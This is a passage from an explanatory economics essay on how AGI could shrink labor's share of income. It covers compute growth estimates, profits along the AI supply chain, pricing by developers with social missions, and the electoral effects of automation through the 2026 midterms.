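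2. **Output becomes a sum.** Before AGI, computers and people need each other, so more computers make workers more valuable. Once compute can do all the essential work, a worker is simply worth a certain amount of compute. If all work is essential, output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all workers), where A is what one unit of compute adds to output.
3. **Wages settle at the cost of replacement.** No firm pays a worker more than the compute that could do the same job, and competition for workers stops firms from paying less.
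4. **The labor share shrinks as compute grows.** Total wages stay tied to the number of workers, while output grows with compute.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, it takes 10 units of compute to replace each one, and a unit of compute adds $3 of output an hour. Each worker then earns $30 an hour, and replacing all of them would take 1,000 units of compute.

| Compute in use | Output per hour | Total wages | Income from compute | Labor share |
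|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 units | $30,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $300,000 | $3,000 | $297,000 | 1% |

The labor share falls from 50% to 1%, although nobody's pay falls and no firm charges more than its costs. In the labor share formula, the markup stays at 1, so the whole fall comes from a decline in the output elasticity of labor.

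Workers who can do several jobs earn the most by doing the one that would take AI the most compute. If compute costs $3 a unit, someone who could translate (4 units an hour) or nurse (10 units an hour) would nurse, for $30 an hour. Work that only people do pays less than it would cost to replace them with AI. If replacing a potter would take 50 units an hour, potters can earn up to $150 an hour, but above that firms would use compute instead. This limit stops their pay from keeping up with output.

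Restrepo points out that this seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that two trading partners gain when each specializes in what it does relatively best. People and computers do still gain from trade, but computing power keeps growing and human labor doesn't, so computers eventually have to do some of every essential kind of work.

Wages can keep rising if AI also does scientific research. In that version of the model, better technology makes both workers and compute more productive. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the parameter that measures this), wages rise by 10% a year and output by 30%, but the labor share still tends to zero.

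### How much compute would it take?

Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute would have to grow before the model's limit on the labor share mattered. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion people perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. He estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹. Compute would therefore have to grow by a factor of 100,000 to 10 million to match human capacity. Labor could then receive at most half of output, which is close to its share today, so the limit would not force the share down before that point.

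*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but that is Restrepo's upper figure for a single brain. If all human brains together came to only 10¹⁸, computers would have overtaken people long ago.

Restrepo's total for computers is a 2023 estimate, and the gap has narrowed since. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so together these chips could perform about 4 × 10²² a second. From that level, compute would have to grow by a factor of 2,000 to 200,000 to match human capacity.

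Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, compute would match human capacity between about 2034 and 2039. But spending on chips can't grow fast enough for that long unless the economy also grows much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so 2.6-fold annual growth requires spending to rise by about 75% a year. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. At 75% annual growth, it would reach about half of today's world output by 2033. If spending instead stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept improving at the same rate, compute would match human capacity between the early 2040s and the early 2050s.

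These dates depend on several assumptions that could be far off. Restrepo also uses a lower figure of 10¹⁵ operations per brain, which would bring the first date forward by about two and a half years. Counting only the hours that people work would reduce human capacity by another factor of ten or so. The brain is only a stand-in for the compute that AI needs, and AI may need much more or much less. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for every task, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and each worker would be worth half as many units. Wages would not change, but the labor share would fall as if compute had doubled.

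### What could keep the labor share up?

In *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) agree that AI could separate growth from human work, but they question several of his assumptions. They give the example of sports, where people pay to watch other people compete. Restrepo argues that in such cases enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an always-available AI matched the world's best therapists.

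Growth can continue even if some services remain human, but those services could stop the labor share from falling to zero. Suppose people always spend 20% of their income on services that they will accept only from a person, and all of that money goes to wages. If income grows tenfold, so does this spending, and the labor share can't fall below 20%. Thompson and colleagues note that people do spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. This protects wages only if they would still pay for a person when a machine could do the job better for less. They probably would for sports, but not for reading medical scans.

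Physical work could also slow the fall in the labor share. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job needs, and he sometimes treats compute as a bundle that includes energy. But estimates of the brain's computing power don't include the cost of a robot's body. If the compute to replace a plumber costs $1 an hour and a suitable robot rents for $40, plumbers can still earn up to $41 an hour. Their pay would depend on how fast factories can build cheaper robots, so manual workers could keep a larger share of income for longer than office workers.

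Growth in the supply of compute may also slow. Thompson and colleagues show that annual gains in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They expect AI chips to meet the same physical limits, but the 49% annual gain that Epoch AI measured since 2023 shows that this has not happened yet. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks AI could already do, even if AI's costs halved every year.

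### What happens to wages along the way

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. If AI can do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually. Pay falls for a while in each affected skill as workers move to other tasks, but total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms aren't ready, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium because their work is a bottleneck for the rest of the economy. When AI can do the last of those tasks, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces them. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting the automation of some tasks and algorithms limiting others.

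Restrepo also argues that workers as a group end up better off than they were without AI. Some of them could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy puts workers where they add the most value, so their total pay must be at least as high as it would be there.

This compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work. Thompson and colleagues object that workers could still lose in going from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one, because many now earn a premium for work that computers can't do. Restrepo's second path allows for such losses.

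Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as tasks ranked by complexity. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human work has a maximum complexity and AI reaches it. Wages can fall even earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks without enough new capital to work with.

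Acemoglu's forecast that AI will barely raise productivity growth is compatible with these results. He looks only ten years ahead and assumes that AI will profitably affect about 5% of tasks. If he is right about the decade, Restrepo's long-run result could still hold, but it would be a poor guide to the labor share in the 2030s.

### Does capital have to take everything?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reaches Restrepo's conclusion through the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. In the past, extra machines were of little use without people to run them, so more capital meant higher wages and lower returns on capital. If robots and computers can run themselves, extra capital stays useful, the elasticity rises above one, and capital's share rises toward 100%. But if AI still depends on people for some important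 goods and services, Trammell and Patel think the labor share could rise, because people would spend more of their income on whatever remained scarce.

Ownership would then determine who has an income. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and capital received all income, the US income Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher because the least wealthy half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and 42% of Americans own no stocks.

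The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. He says it would do so only if capital were a perfect substitute for labor, making labor worthless, or if capital grew forever relative to labor. In Restrepo's model, perfect substitution is not enough. The workers in the example above still earn $30 an hour, and their share stays at 50% if compute stops growing at 1,000 units. A zero labor share therefore requires capital to grow forever in either case.

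Capital grows only while investors earn enough to keep saving, and Albrecht points out that fast progress makes old chips obsolete, which raises the return investors need. This probably delays investment without ending it. Suppose a unit of compute costs $100 and produces $30 a year. If investors want 5% and the unit loses 33% of its value each year because newer chips are cheaper, it has to earn $38, so nobody buys it. A year later, a new unit costs $67 and has to earn only about $25.50, less than the $30 it produces, so investors buy. Investment ends only if extra units add less and less to output, which could happen if land or energy ran short.

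Albrecht therefore describes a middle case, in which capital's share rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and then stops. The table compares the main possibilities.

| Assumption | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|
| People remain essential for some work | Steady or rising |
| Capital replaces labor easily, but investment eventually stops paying | Perhaps 30–50% |
| Compute can do all essential work and keeps growing | Toward zero |
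| Buyers insist on people for some services, whatever machines can do | No lower than those services' share of spending |

### When owners of land, energy or chips gain

If the supply of compute grows faster than the supply of an input it needs to run, the owners of that scarce input gain.

Suppose firms will pay $3 an hour for a unit of compute at today's supply, chips cost $1 an hour including a normal return, and electricity costs $0.20 an hour to generate. If companies can easily add both chips and power, competition brings the price down toward $1.20. If they can make more chips but can't get more power, chip owners compete for electricity until power companies receive $2 of the $3. If power is plentiful and chips are scarce, chip owners receive $2.80.

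In both shortages, $1.80 an hour is pure profit even if no owner has the power to set prices, because the scarce supply is fully used. Pure profit therefore does not prove market power, and breaking up the companies that own the chips would not increase the supply of chips.

A shortage of compute also protects wages for a while. If 10 units of compute can do an hour of a worker's job, replacing the worker costs $30 an hour when compute is $3 a unit, but $12 when it falls to $1.20. However, the goods the worker buys would probably get cheaper too.

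Chips appear to be scarce now. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of using an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for capacity. Some workers are scarce too. Lichtenberg cites data from the hiring platform Skillit showing that construction workers on data centers earn 32% more than those on other projects. Both shortages should ease as factories expand and workers train, unless demand grows faster.

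Land and natural resources are harder to expand. Trammell and Patel estimate that they receive about 5% of world income. They think this share could stay low for a long time, but would eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. As a partial precedent, Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term rise in capital's net share of income in large rich countries came entirely from housing. Housing includes buildings as well as land, so land scarcity may explain only part of that rise.

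Restrepo's argument that workers can't lose fails if land is scarce. Workers in a zone without AI would need land for farms and homes, and developers of data centers and solar farms could outbid them. Restrepo shows that wages and land rents together would still rise, but wages alone might not. He adds that AI could expand the supply of land and energy.

### Can competition make firms automate too much?

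Restrepo assumes that a competitive economy always uses people and compute in the way that maximizes output. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competing firms can automate more than is good even for their owners, because the workers they replace are also customers.

With the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $30 an hour, AI can do a worker's task for $9, so a firm saves $21 by switching. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, which leaves a loss of $21. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $10.50 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that automated loses only $1.50 of those sales, and its six rivals lose the other $9.

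Each task is also harder to automate than the last, and the cost of adapting the firm to AI rises from nothing for the first task to $30 for the last. A firm acting alone keeps automating until this cost reaches $19.50, its $21 saving minus its own $1.50 of lost sales, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count all $10.50 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Automation adds about $1.84 an hour to profit for each task position at 35%, but only about $0.49 at 65%. Every firm would be better off if all of them stopped at 35%, but each one gains by automating more, whatever the others do.

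A single firm that owned the whole industry would stop at 35% because it would bear the entire loss of sales. More competition therefore displaces more wages in this model, which is the opposite of what happens when high markups lower the labor share. Breaking up a dominant firm could both lower prices and speed up automation. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas fix total output in their basic model, so their single firm can't produce less and charge more, as real monopolies do.

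The result also depends on how owners use their income. In the basic model, they spend none of it on the industry's products, so sales drop when income moves from workers to owners. In a whole economy, owners spend or invest their gains, and the money goes to other industries, including data center construction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the excess automation shrinks when owners spend more of their income in the industry. They also acknowledge that their measure of the loss leaves out the effect of lower prices, which let each dollar buy more. The trap is therefore most plausible during a rapid wave of layoffs, when spending falls before displaced workers find new jobs or owners find new investments. Nobody has yet tested the model against data.

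Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task would solve the problem. In the example, the tax would be $9 an hour, equal to the loss one firm imposes on its rivals. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more task. To set the tax correctly, a government would need to know how much income displaced workers recover. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would add to sales, competing firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

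## Would the companies that supply AI keep the gains as profit?

When AI takes over work in a competitive market, buyers get the savings through lower prices, but they get less if the companies that supply the AI can charge much more than their costs. Chip designers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing. Model developers use that computing to train and run models, and application companies build products on them, such as a program that answers an insurer's customers. Some companies do several of these things, as Google does by designing chips, running a cloud service, training models and selling office software.

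### Profits along the supply chain

Chips are the most profitable stage. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 103% in a year. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning it sold its products for about four times what they cost to make. After research and other overhead, its operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating the company's accounting, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), so these figures could change.

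Some of this income is a normal return on past research and other assets. If those assets were worth $300 billion, or about eight years of Nvidia's operating expenses at the current rate, and investors required 15% a year, they would have to earn about $11 billion a quarter, a seventh of the operating income. Most of the rest would be pure profit. Market power probably explains part of it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in early 2024. The current chip shortage probably explains some of it too. Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% next quarter (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

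The evidence on cloud companies is indirect. Epoch AI found a rise in hourly chip prices in 2026, which suggests that companies that already owned chips earned more from them. But cloud companies also have to pay Nvidia's prices when they expand.

The model developer Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. It had $16.3 billion in revenue and an $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B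 compute bill*).

A company can have positive cash flow without earning pure profit. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it has spent about $10 billion more than it has earned since its founding. It has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, about 25 times its annualized first-half revenue.

Application companies probably have the least power over prices. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that the earlier stages of the AI supply chain are more concentrated than the later ones. It also finds that business customers often use several AI suppliers at once, probably to avoid depending on one.

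### A task that costs $100 in wages

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $10. The $10 covers running the AI but not training it. The table shows the most a supplier could charge in four cases.

| Supplier of the AI | Highest price | Margin over running cost | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $99 | $89 | $1 |
| One company, after workers' pay for the task falls to $70 | $69 | $59 | $31 |
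| A leading company and a less reliable free model | $19 | $9 | $81 |
| Several companies with equally good models | $10 | $0 | $90 |

The worker loses the task in every row. The buyer is usually an employer, which passes its saving on to customers if it has competitors.

In the second row, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and would now do the task for $70, so no employer would pay more than that for AI. Automation therefore lowers the price a sole supplier of AI can charge. Under full automation, the cost of AI instead limits what workers can earn.

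The third row involves an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose it also costs $10 a task to run but fails one time in five, and fixing each failure costs $50. Its average cost, including fixes, is then $20 a task, and a leading company whose model never fails has to charge less than that.

The supplier's margin also has to cover training. The developer in the earlier example has to earn about $576 million a year to recover the cost of a $1 billion model over two years. If the model does 100 million tasks a year, that comes to about $6 a task on top of the $10 running cost, so a price of $16 would include no pure profit. If rivals catch up within six months, the developer has to recover the whole cost from 50 million tasks, and the break-even price rises to about $31, roughly three times the running cost.

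But competition among developers doesn't remove profits earlier in the supply chain. If $6 of the $10 running cost pays for chips, and the chip company keeps 67% of its revenue as operating income, as Nvidia does, then about $4 of the $10 is the chip company's profit.

A sole supplier would not always charge the most it could, because a lower price may bring in much more business. Under a standard result called Lerner's rule, profit is highest when

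(price − cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is 3, a sole supplier of AI that costs $10 to run maximizes its profit by charging $15, and buyers keep most of the gain. If it is 1.1, the profit-maximizing price would be $110, which is above the $100 wage, so the supplier charges just under $100. A sole supplier would therefore keep the most from work that people need in roughly fixed amounts, such as tax returns.

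### Will one developer pull ahead?

Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost structure of AI models favors large developers, because training is expensive, running a trained model is comparatively cheap, and the same model can edit text, check code and give health advice. They cite an estimate that spending on computing for training frontier models had roughly tripled each year. If training costs grow faster than revenue, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer needs $2 billion a year for training. Five developers can then cover their training costs. If the $10 billion doubles each year while training costs triple, only two can do so after two years. If revenue grows faster than training costs, the number rises.

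Korinek and Vipra compare this market with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platforms competed at a loss for years, until one or a few survived and earned monopoly profits. The winners benefited from economies of scale, data about users, customers' reluctance to switch, and network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join. Network effects are weaker for AI, because people who use a chatbot gain little when others join. User data helps developers improve their models but isn't the main source of progress.

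At first the market moved away from a single supplier. In September 2023, their first draft described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a large lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and in side-by-side comparisons the top-ranked model beat the fourth-ranked one only 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, judges that Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI "for now".

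An earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, predicted that few companies would supply the most capable models and that competition among the rest would be intense. This fairly describes 2026, when the best open-weight models are some months behind the leaders. A leader can charge high prices mainly for tasks that only its newest model can do, and only until the others catch up. This short lead limits profits more than the number of companies at the frontier does, but only as long as someone keeps releasing good open-weight models.

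Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of the chain, can either lower or raise prices. Suppose a model costs $10 to run and the elasticity of demand is 3. A developer with no rivals that sells directly to customers charges $15. If it sells through an application company that also has no rivals, that company adds its own 50% markup and customers pay $22.50. A merger would bring the price back to $15.

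But an integrated company can deny its rivals something they need. Korinek and Vipra warn that cloud companies could use exclusive contracts to gain power over developers, and that companies with large stores of data can train on it while blocking others from using it. In November 2026, secwatch.observer reported that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. If Nvidia favored its own products on the site, it could weaken the competition that now holds down model prices. But Nvidia also has a reason to keep the site open, because cheap models increase demand for chips.

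### What would make a lead last?

A lead would last longer if AI greatly sped up AI research, because a developer with a better model than its rivals could use it to build the next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this the "intelligence feedback loop". Suppose the leader's model lets it do two years of research in one year, while its rival's model allows only a year and a half. The leader's advantage then grows by half a year of progress every year.

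A leading developer can stay ahead by using its own models for research only if research doesn't get harder faster than the models improve and rivals don't have access to an equally good model. If the leader sells its best model, rivals can use it for their own research, so the leader has a reason to keep it to itself. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools, subject to safety limits.

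Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built on this loop, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves the loop. If several developers use AI for research equally well, the loop speeds them all up without extending anyone's lead.

Long-term contracts for scarce chips and exclusive data can also preserve a lead. Customers' reluctance to switch can too, for example after a firm has built its procedures around one model. But these advantages wouldn't last if a rival's model were much better or cheaper, and so far rivals have caught up repeatedly. Developers are therefore unlikely to keep most of the gains while rivals keep catching up. A lasting research lead would change that, and chip companies can keep a large part of the gains in either case.

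### When a country imports its AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys AI from a foreign company. In the main version, one part of the economy can use AI to replace all its less-skilled workers. The displaced workers move to the other part, which doesn't use AI, and their pay falls as more of them compete for work there. The money that firms pay for AI leaves the country. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that the model also roughly describes countries with their own AI companies if the profits reach few people.

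The supplier can charge a usage fee for each unit a firm produces and an access fee that each firm pays to use AI at all. It can't set these so high that a firm would do better by going back to human workers. Because other firms have already automated, displaced workers cost less, which lowers the limit. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest combinations of fees that firms will accept the "adoption frontier".

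The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical industry. Making a unit without AI would cost $80 at the new, lower wages. Making it with AI costs $20 for skilled workers plus the usage fee. Each firm also has $50,000 of other fixed costs, and competition between firms' products leads them to charge 50% more than a unit costs. Wages and total spending stay the same throughout.

| | Usage fee only | Best mix of fees for the supplier | Usage fee capped at $20 |
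|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee per unit | $60 | $31 | $20 |
| Access fee per firm | $0 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Price of a unit | $120 | $76 | $60 |
| Number of firms | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| Supplier's part of customers' spending | 50% | 60% | 58% |

When a regulator caps the usage fee at $20, the supplier doubles the access fee and loses almost nothing. The price of a unit falls, but there are fewer firms, so customers have less choice. In the model, these two effects on customers cancel exactly. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a regulator has to limit both fees.

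They also describe a "double harm" to displaced workers. Suppose AI cuts a worker's pay from $100 to $85 a day but makes half of what the worker buys 20% cheaper. The cost of living falls by 10%, so the worker's pay buys about 6% less than before. If the AI supplier then raises its fees until those products return to their original prices, the worker's pay buys 15% less than before AI. In many models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaced because firms hire some of them back. In this model, firms either automate completely or not at all, so a price rise below the limit brings back no jobs.

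This is a theoretical result, and Athey and Scott Morton don't estimate how large the effects would be. They find that if the supplier charges only a usage fee, the country as a whole usually still gains from AI, although less-skilled workers' real pay typically falls. They also warn that strict limits on profits could weaken the incentive to develop better AI, and that concentrated ownership could give AI companies political influence that makes their profits harder to tax.

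If a country imports its AI, its labor share would understate the loss. Suppose a country has $1,000 of output, of which $600 goes to workers, and its firms replace $100 of wages with $99 of AI. If the supplier is domestic, output stays at about $1,000 and the labor share falls from 60% to 50%. If the supplier is foreign, the AI counts as an import and output falls to $901, so the labor share falls only to 55.5% even though the country is poorer.

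Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who published a comment on the paper, explained her objection in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025). She argues that the effect on welfare depends on how suppliers make money, and that economists have often predicted this badly. In the late 1990s, many people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney for prominent placement in its web browser. Instead, advertising ended up paying for much of the web, and creating content became more competitive. If advertising pays for AI, a monopolist has no subscription price to raise. Tucker also sees little evidence so far of the network effects or economies of scale that would keep rivals out.

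Tucker's objection is stronger for chatbots that people use at home than for AI that replaces workers. An insurer that automates its call center buys AI directly, and advertisers are unlikely to pay for it. She agrees that the outcome for such sales depends on how much suppliers compete with each other and how much the firms that buy from them do.

### How should a developer with a social mission set its price?

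OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim to benefit humanity as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculate what prices such a company should charge if it has no rivals. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They change Lerner's rule to

(price − cost) / price = M / elasticity of demand

A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. Caring about the total benefit to the economy lowers M, because a lower price lets more people use AI. Caring about stable wages raises it, sometimes above 1, because a higher price slows the fall in wages.

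Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI can do each job at half its current cost and that the elasticity of demand for the work is 3. The table shows how far above cost each company would set its price.

| What the company values | When AI arrives | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total benefit | 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | More than 32%, especially for low-paid jobs | 50% |
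| Profit, total benefit, equality and stable wages | 33% for low-paid jobs, 15% for high-paid jobs | 20% |

The profit-seeking company raises its price as its competitors, human workers, leave the occupation. The model assumes that 4% leave each year, until the company is the only supplier. A government that set the price to balance total benefit and stable wages would add only 7% for the lowest-paid jobs at first, and eventually nothing.

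Concern for equality hardly changes these prices, because low-paid workers often live in households with other income. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a developer with considerable market power helps society most by not using it, except perhaps in the first years. If developers compete, the case for cutting prices is weaker because prices are already close to cost.

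The advice would be hard to follow. A developer that gives up profit has less money for compute and may fall behind rivals with no such mission. The calculation also omits training costs, and a long-run price 20% above running costs may not cover the cost of training the next model.

### Does a high AI price slow displacement?

A high price for AI can slow displacement if the supplier has to charge the same price for every task, because people keep the work that pays less than that price. Suppose three tasks cost $100, $60 and $30 in wages, and AI can do any of them for $10. A supplier limited to one price earns the most by charging just under $60, so two tasks go to AI and people keep the $30 one. If it can charge a different price for each task, it undercuts all three wages and people lose all the work. Competition between suppliers would also move all three tasks to AI, by pushing the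 price down to $10.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a high price protects wages even though the supplier charges a different price for each occupation. The supplier limits how much AI it sells, because selling more would lower both its price and workers' pay. By their formulas, AI sold at the most profitable price initially does about 2.5 times the work that people did before, and pay in the occupation falls by about a third. If competition pushed the price down to cost, AI would do seven times the work that people did before, and pay would fall by half.

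Athey and Scott Morton find no such protection, because in their model firms that use AI no longer need any less-skilled workers. Their assumption fits a call center that closes, while Lehr and Restrepo's fits an occupation in which people and AI compete for a growing amount of work.

A monopoly price works much like the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, except that the supplier's owners receive the money. A government could give the tax revenue to displaced workers. But Lehr and Restrepo warn that if the supplier already charges a monopoly price, adding a tax would cost consumers a lot and protect workers only a little.

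## How would displaced wages affect the stability of AI governance?

AI governance means the laws, regulators, safety standards, company commitments and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI. It is politically stable if these constraints survive elections, lobbying and economic shocks. Strict rules are not always stable. A country might ban new data centers one year and lift the ban after the next election, while a modest testing requirement that both main parties accept could last for decades.

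American AI rules are not yet stable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and in March 2026 the White House released a national framework that focused on overriding state rules.

If workers lose pay to AI, people could vote differently, tax revenue could fall, and workers could lose some of the influence that comes from governments needing their labor. These effects could occur even if no company had market power.

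### Votes after earlier waves of automation

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied 83 national elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. The researchers measured each region's exposure to industrial robots by the industries it had specialized in beforehand. Because a country's own robot purchases may reflect an economic boom, they predicted those purchases from robot adoption in other countries. Radical-right parties, which averaged 5.7% of the vote, won about 1.8 percentage points more where exposure was one standard deviation higher.

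The range of uncertainty is wide, roughly 0.2 to 3.4 points, and the effect is about 0.8 points without the adjustment for booms. The study compares regions within the same election, so it can't show how robots changed the national result. A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), found that the link between individuals' exposure and their votes held after controlling for nativism, worries about status, cultural traditionalism and globalization.

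In survey data, people more exposed to automation were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less likely to think they could influence politics. Left-wing parties gained nothing, although workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that mainstream parties had become too similar on welfare policy and that promises of compensation had lost credibility after the financial crisis. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions was probably part of the reason. In a later paper, Anelli and coauthors found that union membership fell in European regions with more robots because jobs moved to industries with fewer union members.

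Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 American counties in *Political machinery*. They found that from 2012 to 2016, when Donald Trump was the candidate, the Republican share of the two-party vote rose about 1.3 points more for each extra unit of robot exposure. The average county's exposure had risen by 0.82 units. They estimated that if exposure had risen by 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency.

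That result is fragile. In the recalculation, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, or roughly 600 votes. The 1.3-point estimate also comes from a method that predicts exposure from each area's industries in 1980. A direct comparison with the same controls gives 0.5 points, which would have flipped only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. Frey and colleagues urge care in interpreting the exercise.

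Automation does not always cause a backlash. In the twentieth century, telephone operators and longshoremen lost their jobs to machines, but most American workers could move to better-paid work. In Britain, by contrast, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14%. Workers smashed machines and petitioned Parliament, but most of them couldn't vote, and the government acted against the protesters.

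### What voters wanted in 2026

AI has displaced little pay so far, so recent public opinion mostly reflects what people expect. In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

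Whether polls show that such worries decided votes in the November midterm elections depends on how pollsters asked. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite polls for the New York Times and Reuters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites one by the Republican firm Cygnal, and Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll.

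| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centers |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of all the options |
| NBC, exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to your vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

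These answers are compatible, because a voter may care about data centers and still care more about prices. The clearest result came from local ballots, where voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills and water use, so the votes are only indirect evidence about wages. Jobs came up in Cygnal's focus groups, where participants described data centers as buildings where "nobody actually works".

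Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Chow concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that this opposition helped shape key races.

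Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees and argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit polls support Hashim. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party.

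### Safety rules, bans or swings between parties

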